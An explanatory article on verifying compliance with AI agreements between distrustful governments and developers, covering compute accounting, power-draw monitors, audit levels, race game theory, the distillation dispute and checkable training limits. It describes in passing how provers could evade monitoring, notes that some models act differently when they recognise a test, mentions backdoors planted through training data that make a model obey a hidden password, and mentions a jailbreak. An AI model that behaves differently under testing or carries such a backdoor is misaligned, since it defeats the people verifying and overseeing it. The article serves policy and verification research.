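# Verifying AI systems when governments and developers do not trust each other

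## What it means to verify AI without trusting its operator

AI verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is following a rule about artificial intelligence, without relying on that other party's word. The rule may come from a law, treaty, contract or public promise. It might forbid training a model above a certain size, require safety tests before release, or require a cloud company to process a customer's data with only one particular model. The party bound by the rule usually controls most of the evidence, such as the machines, the logs and the staff who know what happened, and it may benefit from lying.

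Checking is only one part of such an arrangement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of technical checks for international AI agreements, distinguishes the rules, the institutions that enforce them, and the technical mechanisms that check compliance. A verifier may establish that a developer trained a model with fewer than some number of operations. But as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, even good checking does not settle whether that number separates dangerous models from the rest.

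### Prover, verifier, claim and evidence

The *prover* is the developer, data centre operator or state whose conduct is in question. The *verifier* is the party that checks that conduct, such as a regulator, a rival state, an auditor or an international body. Both terms come from computer security, and "prover" does not imply that the party is honest. When two states make an agreement, each is normally both prover and verifier.

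*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a design for monitoring large training runs, borrows the "covert adversary" from cryptography to describe how much dishonesty a verifier should expect. A covert adversary may benefit from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Imperfect checks can work against such a party because a fair chance of detection, together with a serious penalty, may be enough to make cheating not worth the risk. Checks alone would not stop a prover that was willing to break the rule openly.

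The verifier also needs a claim specific enough to check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear. Its list of claims that developers might make includes a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests", which probably no log or inspection could refute. But a single reliable record of another program running on the chips would refute the claim that "these chips ran only this model in March".

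Evidence can be a log, a measurement, a test result or a witness's account. It supports a claim only through an argument, and the argument may be the weak part. For example, a low electricity reading suggests that a data centre did little computing only if a given amount of computing always takes about the same energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that the energy per operation varies widely with settings that the operator controls.

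### Chips, training, weights and inference

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called *weights*. *Training* is the computation that sets or changes them. A program runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Developers often follow a long first run with shorter *fine-tuning* to shape the model's behaviour. *Inference* means running the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer or a piece of code. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having to train it.

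AI computation runs mostly on specialised chips that carry out many multiplications at once. Engineers link these chips into clusters, and a data centre houses one or more clusters. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. Ten thousand A100s running at that rate for 90 days would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, though real training runs reach only part of the peak rate.

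Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to build a model. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider computing power the easiest of these to control, because chips are physical objects while data and code are easy to copy. The scale of a large training run also makes it easier to detect. Harack and colleagues estimate that the largest models of 2025 required tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

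Chips are still an imperfect basis for verification. The same hardware can train a model for medicine or for crime, and as Shavit observes, the difference may lie only in the code and data. Hardware checks also become much less effective once training is over. Someone can copy the weights without leaving a trace and run the model on consumer graphics cards, since inference needs far less communication between chips than training does.

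### Declared and undeclared work

Verification usually starts from a report by the prover. Computing that appears in the report is *declared work*, and any other computing, whether on known or hidden chips, is *undeclared work*. Every scheme therefore has to check whether the report is accurate and complete.

Baker and colleagues base their framework on this split and divide each half in two. To establish accuracy, the verifier checks that the declared computing took place as described and that it complies with the rule, since a prover may truthfully report something forbidden and hope nobody notices. To establish completeness, the verifier checks that known data centres did no undeclared large-scale work and that no large stock of chips exists elsewhere.

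Suppose an operator with 10,000 chips declares that over 30 days, 6,000 of them trained a model to read medical scans and 4,000 stood idle. The verifier obtains the code and data, repeats the whole run, and gets exactly the same result. This fully accounts for 4.32 million chip-hours, but the operator had 7.2 million available. The repeated run provides no information about the other 2.88 million, which could have been used for a prohibited model, or about a second building that the operator never mentioned.

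Conversely, if the verifier could show that the 4,000 chips were idle and that no second building existed, but had never repeated the run, the "medical" model might be any kind of model.

Measurements support the example. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has a perfect power meter and that all the declared work really ran, then ask how much additional computing could go undetected. In their A100 tests, a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide additional work equal to at least 41% of what the machine could have done in the same period at its peak rate for the declared number format.

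Completeness is the harder of the two in principle. A prover can show that something exists by producing it, but showing that something does not exist means ruling out every place it might be. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. They think the burden is eased somewhat because computing power is finite, so each chip-hour the prover accounts for cannot have been used for something else. If the operator in the example could account for 9,500 of its chips, only 360,000 chip-hours would remain for cheating. This calculation depends on an accurate count of the operator's chips. If the operator secretly owns 15,000, the result is far too low. Shavit therefore combines checks on the chips and in the data centre with tracking of the chip supply.

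Strong verification of accuracy cannot make up for weak verification of completeness, because a prover that wants to cheat will look for the check it is most likely to pass. Baker and colleagues estimate that the whole scheme's chance of detecting cheating is roughly the chance at that weakest check.

### Secrets on both sides

The verifier could settle most questions of accuracy if the prover handed over its weights, training data, code and logs, but few provers would agree to that. The weights may have cost a lot to produce, the data may include customers' private records, and a state may be using the same chips for intelligence work. Even a list of chip locations could help an attacker. Harack and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security, which has obstructed weapons inspections in the past. The trade-off is worst when a check exposes sensitive material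 that has nothing to do with the rule. Ideally the verifier would learn only whether the prover had kept the rule.

The verifier has secrets to protect too. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons. A test of whether a model can help to make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. And a prover that has seen the questions can "teach to the test" by producing a model that passes but defeats the purpose of the rule.

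Each side wants to inspect something the other wants to keep secret. The prover worries that a secret test could be a tool for extracting its model, and the verifier worries that the prover has swapped in a harmless model for the test. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the prover confirm that a test can output only a pass or a fail, so that it can leak little information. Confidential computing (running code in a protected part of a chip) and zero-knowledge proofs (showing that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs) serve the same purpose. Harack reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code and then run it on data that they kept secret from one another.

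A verifier who receives only a pass or fail cannot investigate a surprising result without asking for more information, which restarts the dispute over secrets.

### Missed violations and false alarms

A check can produce a *missed violation*, in which it fails to reveal a breach, or a *false alarm*, in which it warns of a violation that did not take place. The rate of one error is not very informative without the rate of the other, because an alarm that sounds continuously would never miss a violation.

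In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a monitor on a single chip's electricity supply detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is an excellent result for one chip, but even a small error rate produces many false alarms in a data centre. If 10,000 chips each had such a monitor and the alarms came at the same rate, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is far too few to estimate the rate reliably, though, and a real scheme would probably combine signals before accusing anyone.

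The verifier can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more missed violations, or the reverse, for instance by changing the threshold at which an alarm sounds. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error would do. A missed violation may leave a rival with a dangerous model that nobody else knows about, while a false alarm may force an honest prover to reveal its secrets to show that it complied. A lack of alarms does not by itself show that there were no violations. When Kimpson set up the same monitor with an incomplete reference recording, it raised no alarm on declared work but missed all 188 episodes.

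### Evidence that survives a cheating prover

Much of what outsiders know about advanced AI comes from its developers, who make voluntary commitments and publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, notes that system cards have become widespread since 2019 and that such reporting depends on the companies' willingness. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons, also receives reports from the states it monitors, but it compares them with its own inspections and outside sources. Self-reports are still useful because they commit the party making them to specific claims that other evidence may contradict. Without such evidence, they are least reliable when that party has something to hide.

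Independent audits can still depend on trusting the operator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system and take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not deliberate concealment. At the second level, auditors spend months, repeat some of the company's own tests and interview staff, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. The third level should expose most concealment, but it relies on monitoring equipment working as intended. Only the fourth level, which the paper calls "treaty-grade", is meant to hold against a well-funded party that exploits every opportunity to cheat, so parties that deeply distrust each other need this level. In January 2026 the paper judged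 the upper two levels not yet feasible, and gave late 2027 as a possible date for the fourth if major investment began soon.

Evidence that the prover cannot easily fake may still require its participation. Satellites and spies don't need the prover's permission, but Harack and colleagues doubt that either can give reliable and continuing access to the details of a rival's computing. Inspectors need access to the machines or their records for that. The prover can refuse, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do.

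### A short history of the field

AI verification grew out of dissatisfaction with ethics principles. The 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues, which followed a workshop in April 2019, argued that these principles are not binding and that outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer follows them. It recommended ten measures, from independent auditing to precise accounts of the computing power used in a project, and drew a connection to arms control. In 2023 Shavit detailed a scheme in which chips would store occasional snapshots of a model's weights, developers would keep training records that inspectors could match to the snapshots, and governments would track the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a recently formed research field with three major works, one by Scher and Thiergart from 2024 and two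 reports on international agreements from 2025. In one of the 2025 reports, Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify rules on data centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. In the other, Baker and colleagues outlined six largely independent layers of checks and warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined attack.

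## Identify who might cheat when AI crosses borders

How strong the checks need to be depends on who might try to defeat them. A hospital may suspect that its AI supplier has switched to a cheaper model, and a government may suspect that a rival state is hiding a training run. A state can do far more to hide the truth than a supplier can.

### Why goodwill is weak ground

Within one country, a company that breaks a rule usually answers to courts and regulators that can search its offices, question its staff and fine it. These powers are weaker across borders. Suppose a hospital in Kenya uses a model that a Californian company trained and another company runs on chips in Ireland. The Kenyan health regulator can give orders to the hospital, but it cannot seize logs in Ireland or question engineers in California. It can ask Irish and American officials for help, though they may have other priorities.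 It can also ban the product, but only if it finds out that something is wrong.

Secrecy makes it harder to identify who might cheat. To protect trade secrets, an honest developer may refuse to show a foreign regulator the same logs that a dishonest one would hide. If the data centre also does work for its own government, the law may forbid the operator to open it to foreigners at all. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt unless the parties agreed beforehand on what each must reveal.

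Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that some governments would see a strategic benefit in violating an AI agreement, and conclude that the others should be able to check compliance instead of relying on goodwill. A limit on training is most tempting to break when everyone else keeps it, because the violator then has the only model above the limit.

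### The race as a two-player game

Game theory can describe this temptation precisely. Suppose two rivals, A and B, have agreed to limit how powerful their AI models can be. Each secretly decides whether to keep the limit or break it. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
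| **A breaks the limit** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking the limit whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. Each ends up with 1, when each would have had 3 if both had kept the limit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the name to the leading AI companies.

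A promise to keep the limit does not change these numbers, but verification can if B responds to what it learns. Suppose B abandons the limit as soon as it detects a breach, so that A gets 1 instead of 4. If the chance of detection is *p*, breaking the limit gives A an average of 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Keeping it gives 3, so A does better to keep the limit when *p* is above one third. Because A stands to lose B's restraint, this works without a court or fine, which is useful between states.

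Even then, A should break the limit if it expects B to do so from the start. Verification only adds a second stable outcome, in which both sides keep the limit because each expects the other to. John Strand, who owns a security company, similarly said in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* that slowing down works only for those who believe the other side will slow down too.

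The required chance of detection depends heavily on the payoffs. If breaking the limit alone were worth 10 instead of 4, *p* would have to exceed 78%. False alarms also raise the required chance. If B has a 20% chance of wrongly accusing A and then abandoning the limit, keeping the limit is worth only 2.6 to A on average, and the threshold with the original payoff of 4 rises from 33% to 47%.

Sometimes no chance of detection is high enough to deter A. If B discovers the breach too late to catch up, A might still get 3.5, which is more than it gets by complying. The same happens if B detects the breach but does nothing. Verification also can't help if one side would rather race than have both sides hold back. President Trump took roughly this position in September 2026 when he rejected a slowdown. According to TechRadar, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he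 wanted to keep it that way.

The payoffs are disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, warns of a commercial "race to the bottom" but also fears leaving AI to authoritarian powers. Bauschard, in *The Race to What?* (2026), agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small lead in models may not bring military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If breaking the limit alone were worth only 3.1, a 5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. A designer who assumes every lead is decisive will therefore demand much stronger checks than one who agrees with Bauschard.

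### How developers describe their own position

Many people inside the AI companies say they are in this kind of race. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on July 28, employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The reasoning Nolan describes is the same as in the game. Nolan writes that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies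 want a neutral party to verify that everyone has slowed down.

Almost half of the signatures came from Anthropic, so the signers are not a cross-section of the industry. Thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, which makes it good evidence of how their leaders want others to see their position. It is weaker evidence that the companies cannot slow down, since a company that did not want to slow down would find the same argument convenient.

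Critics attacked the statement and Amodei's later essay for several reasons. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by thezvi, thought the statement played down the chance that AI destroys humanity. If that chance is high, a government that broke the limit alone would not get the payoff of 4, because its people would die with everyone else. A government that believed this would keep to the limit without any verification, but it would still want to verify the conduct of rivals who did not believe it.

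Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Amodei had offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and compared them to supervisors stationed in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators with lower pay and a desk at Anthropic would either apply for jobs there or be outmatched. His objection fits the game, in which detecting a breach achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it.

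The Chinese government was no more receptive than Trump. After Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, a foreign ministry spokesperson called such talk "fearmongering", TechRadar reported. Security experts can read a call for mutual limits as an offer, but a rival may see it as an attempt to lock in the other side's lead. The rival would be just as suspicious of a verifier from the leading country.

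### The dispute over distilled models

The dispute over *distillation* shows how two governments can argue about cheating when neither has all the evidence. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, includes one such case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in November 2024 how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is not illegal and developers in many countries use it, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competitor.

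In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that they had been targets of distillation. Chinese companies had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic figures reported by Lawfare. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing concrete.

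In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on September 8, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but say the six companies evaded regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from the models. They consider this the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Later that month, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

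China answered the agencies within a day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength, and that the ministry urged the United States to stop its "unfounded accusations". Four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to the reporter. The commerce ministry also called the charges groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral and common practice, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported that the ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies distilled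 Chinese models.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers use distillation, since some of them have published their methods. It is much less clear how much of their progress it explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when American officials made similar claims about that model in July, researchers objected that evidence was lacking. The agencies' September account also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

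To settle the matter, the verifier would have to match the American companies' logs with the Chinese companies' training data, and each side has strong reasons to keep its records secret. The logs show who sent requests and what the models answered, but not what happened to the answers. The training data would show that, but American investigators cannot demand to see it.

### When governments test foreign models

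A government can test a foreign model without the developer's help if the developer has published the weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models this way and reported in September 2025 that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. Readers had reason to be cautious about these findings because they came from a rival government, but anyone with enough hardware could download the weights and repeat the tests.

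Such a test covers only the published weights. A company may serve customers a different model through its own website, and may keep its best model private. Scher and Thiergart list three problems for governments evaluating each other's models: confirming they have the right model, protecting both sides' secrets and making the tests informative. Publishing the weights removes most of the secrecy problem. To test a private model, the foreign government needs the developer's cooperation. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

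### The suspension of June 2026

A foreign customer may also need protection from the supplier's government. On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Selected partners got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and the department lifted the controls on June 30.

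Five Democratic senators gave this account in a letter of August 3, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The department had cited a national security concern without saying what it was. Officials later described a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards. The senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but called its approach ad hoc and unpredictable. They warned that customers might turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise shows what some investors expected, but not whether customers switched.

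Foreign customers lost access without warning, for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Even perfect evidence that Anthropic was keeping its promises would not have protected them. The senators also asked the administration which legal powers it relies on when it requires a company to modify a model. Such requirements also matter to foreign buyers, because a model they tested in May may behave differently after a private instruction in June. They would need evidence of which model is running now and a fallback in case the service stops.

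### A threat table for the designer

These cases involve companies and governments with very different aims and powers. The following table sets out six threats that a designer should consider.

| Who might cheat | Motive | Resources | Control over the site and the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm cutting costs | Save money on safety tests, security or record-keeping | Ordinary staff and budget; stops when cheating costs more than it saves | Runs the site and writes the records, though suppliers and auditors see part of them |
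| A firm hiding a safety problem | Protect a launch, a share price or a legal position | Expert engineers and lawyers | Chooses which models, test results and staff outsiders see |
| An operator serving a different model | Charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one, or obey a secret order | Very little; changing a setting may be enough | Controls the servers, while the customer sees only the answers |
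| A state running a secret project | Gain a military or economic lead while rivals hold back | Intelligence services, chip experts, hidden sites and years to prepare | Controls territory and law, and can order companies to lie |
| A verifier using access to spy | Learn a rival's methods, copy its weights or locate its military computing | Possibly an intelligence service | Sees only what the agreement allows, but may design the tests and instruments |
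| An insider | Money, conviction, a grievance or foreign pressure | Personal knowledge, passwords and keys | Can copy or alter whatever the job gives access to, perhaps without the employer's knowledge |

The categories can overlap. The US agencies accused six companies but added that the companies' government probably knew. That claim alone would not put the companies in the same category as a secret state project, because a government can know about a practice without directing it. But if a state shields a company from inspectors or helps it forge records, checks designed for an ordinary company are no longer adequate. A well-meaning supplier can also become a threat to its customers if its government orders it to change a model and keep the change secret.

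Parties other than the prover also need watching. Chinese officials, for instance, have voiced suspicions about tracking features in American chips. An insider can harm either side by copying weights or switching off a sensor, but insiders can also be the verifier's best source. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of claims, because employees may know what the official records leave out.

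### Setting the threat too low or too high

Suppose a company sells answers from a large model that costs $10 million a year to run. It could save $6 million by secretly serving a smaller one. If an audit had a 50% chance of catching the switch and the contract penalty were $20 million, cheating would cost the company $10 million on average. That is more than it would save, so a company that cares only about money should keep serving the large model.

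The same audit would do little against a state hiding a military project. The state would hardly notice a $20 million penalty. It could also prepare the site and coach the staff before the auditors arrived, so the chance of detection would probably be far below 50%. A clean result would make things worse if a rival held back because of it.

Harack considers existing confidential computing probably good enough to protect commercial models during checks, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. States may also be able to hide training from verifiers who watch only the largest sites. Large training runs normally take place in a few big data centres, but a state evading a ban could spread one across many smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part, and conclude that verifiers may have to monitor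 even fairly small data centres when the opponent is a state.

Suppose the customer in the first example demanded protection against a hostile state, with permanent inspectors and tamper-proof sensors at a cost of $15 million a year. The company would spend more on proving which model it runs than on running it. It might pass the cost on to the customer or leave the market to larger competitors. It would also have to expose more of its business to the inspectors, which increases the risk of spying. Some of the strongest checks do not exist yet, so a customer that insists on them may get none.

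A designer can avoid some of this waste by deciding separately for each promise what kind of threat to plan for. A hospital might accept an ordinary audit of its supplier's record-keeping but want stronger evidence about which model reads its scans, since switching models is easy and could harm patients. Two rival states that limit large training runs have to plan for each other's intelligence services from the start, but they don't need to apply the same checks to every company that rents a few dozen chips.

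## Turn a rule into a claim that can be checked

The rule "Do not build dangerous models" would be hard to check even if everybody were honest, because a developer and a regulator could read the same test results and disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The parties first have to replace this rule with a claim that evidence could refute. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers this step before methods of checking. The choice of claim also affects which equipment is worth building. The hardware engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, asks governments and companies which claims matter most to them, since some tools can check several rules and others only one.

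### From an aim to a claim

Suppose two governments fear models that could help someone make a biological weapon. They could forbid any model that scores above a certain level on a test of that skill. This rule closely matches what they want to prevent, but it depends on a good test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says the science of such tests is at an early stage and warns that models are improving faster than anyone's ability to test them.

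The governments could instead limit the computation used for training. The most capable models tend to come from the largest runs, which are also the easiest to detect. But the limit would stop a large model that is harmless and miss a small one that is dangerous. MIRI therefore calls training computation a useful but imperfect proxy.

Sometimes a designer can replace a vague term with something much easier to check. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies devote at least 25% or so of their computing to safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell that research from work that makes models more capable, so they would check whether the company had published all the code and outputs from that share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the share for secret improvements would have to reveal them to its rivals. The paper also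 proposes a cap on the capability of models used to automate AI research. Auditors could check a model's age instead of its capability, with companies allowed to use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

A checkable claim needs an object, a threshold, a period and a kind of evidence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) supplies these for a rule on how companies divide their computing. The object is "capabilities" work, which is anything that helps make models more capable. The threshold is a share of all chip-hours, 20% in one example, and the period could be two weeks. The evidence is a database that lists every job, and an outside auditor checks it. The object is the weak part, because Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and a company could relabel some of it. They would therefore have the company describe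 a random sample of about 30 projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four sources of evidence: human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what a developer did, and protection for employees who report what they know.

### Four claims

The table lists four claims that recur in proposals for AI agreements. A *cryptographic commitment* is a short code, computed from data, that lets the verifier detect later changes to the data without revealing it.

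| Claim | Object | Threshold | Period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Every run by the prover, at any site | 10²⁶ FLOP in total | One year, plus earlier work on the same weights | Job logs, with samples that the verifier repeats |
| These chips do inference only | Chips on a numbered list | No training | Continuous | Records of the data entering and leaving the chips |
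| The model served is the one the verifier tested | One set of weights and the software around it | Exact match | Every answer during the contract | A commitment to the tested model, and proof that it produced the answer |
| Training followed the agreed code and data | One named model | Repeated steps agree within a set rounding error | From the first weights to the last | Commitments to code, data and saved weights, with repeated steps |

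Lawmakers already use the first kind. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that enforcing these thresholds depends on developers' own reports.

The inference-only claim depends on what counts as inference. A chip does the same calculation whether it runs an approved model to answer a customer or to write training examples for a new model. The parties therefore have to agree on where the outputs may go as well as what the chips may do.

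A verifier cannot check the third claim just by reading the answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that the output is an unreliable guide to which model produced it, even when the answers are good. The parties also have to decide what "the model" includes. Operators often round the weights to save memory, which changes nearly every weight but perhaps few of the answers. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may be a separate program. If the verifier tested the model with its filter but the claim covers only the weights, the operator can remove the filter and still comply.

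The verifier would learn the most about how the model was made from the fourth claim. It could show, for instance, that nobody added secret examples that teach the model to obey a hidden password. But the parties have to agree on the code and data, which developers guard closely. Engineers also change the code during long runs to fix problems, so the parties need a procedure for approving changes.

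### A training limit in numbers

Suppose the first claim sets a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak rate of NVIDIA's H100 in a common 16-bit format. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume the run achieves 40% of the peak. Engineers call this percentage the *utilisation*.

- Each chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
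- The run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
- Dividing by 3,600 gives about 69 million chip-hours.

On 100,000 chips, this takes 694 hours, or about 29 days. A site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months, and one with 1,000 chips nearly eight years. The verifier can therefore ignore very small sites, as long as they are not working together.

A verifier who counts chip-hours still has to know the utilisation. If the prover achieved 40% but declared 20%, the calculated total for the same 69 million chip-hours would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the limit. The rule must also specify how to count operations on numbers with fewer bits, because an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

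### Why a fixed threshold ages

Suppose, for illustration, that three years later chips are 2.5 times as fast and better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given model each year. The next table shows what it would take to build a model as capable as the one from the original run.

| Situation | FLOP | Chip-hours | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 10²⁶ | 69 million | 29 days |
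| Faster chips only | 10²⁶ | 28 million | 12 days |
| Better algorithms only | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 million | 3.6 days |
| Both | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 million | 1.4 days |

Faster chips shorten the forbidden run, but it still exceeds the limit. Better algorithms weaken the rule more, because the developer can build the same model with an eighth of the permitted computation. The limit would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP to keep its original effect. Even with 10,000 of the old chips, a site could reach that in 36 days, so the verifier would have to watch many more sites.

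Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well enough to write a reliable schedule into a treaty. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) estimates that a tenfold cut in the computing available for AI research would slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a factor of about six, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Larsen attributes most of this uncertainty to uncertainty about the current rate of software progress.

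A developer can also split the run across sites or years. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could complete the original run in 29 days if the links between them were fast enough, and each site would perform only 10²⁵ FLOP, so a limit per site would miss the run. A limit per year would miss it if the developer trained up to the limit in December and continued from the same weights in January. The claim therefore has to cover all the computation used to produce a set of weights, wherever and whenever it took place.

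Reinforcement learning complicates the count further. The model produces many practice answers, which is inference, then a program scores them and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. If a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on adjusting the weights and 12 × 10²⁵ on practice answers, the total is twice the limit, but the developer would still comply with a rule that counts only the adjustments. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord expects the effects of inference growth on governance to depend crucially on whether the added inference is used to serve users or to train models in this way.

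Limiting the result of training might avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. An algorithm that improved the model's predictions would count against such a limit, however little computation it used. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect advances made after the first stage of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider the limit worthwhile but weaker than other options, partly because developers could game it. For example, they think it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

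### Inference first, or training as well?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and delay building it until 2040. The verification plan puts inference-only checks first and verified training later.

One reason for this order is that if all training is forbidden on the monitored chips, nobody has to work out how large a training run was or what it taught the model. Lifland and colleagues, several of whom also wrote Plan A, regard an inference-only rule as a stopgap until there are measures that let training resume. Another reason is that training involves more traffic between chips than inference does. In experiments for MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, limits on that traffic distinguished training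 from inference.

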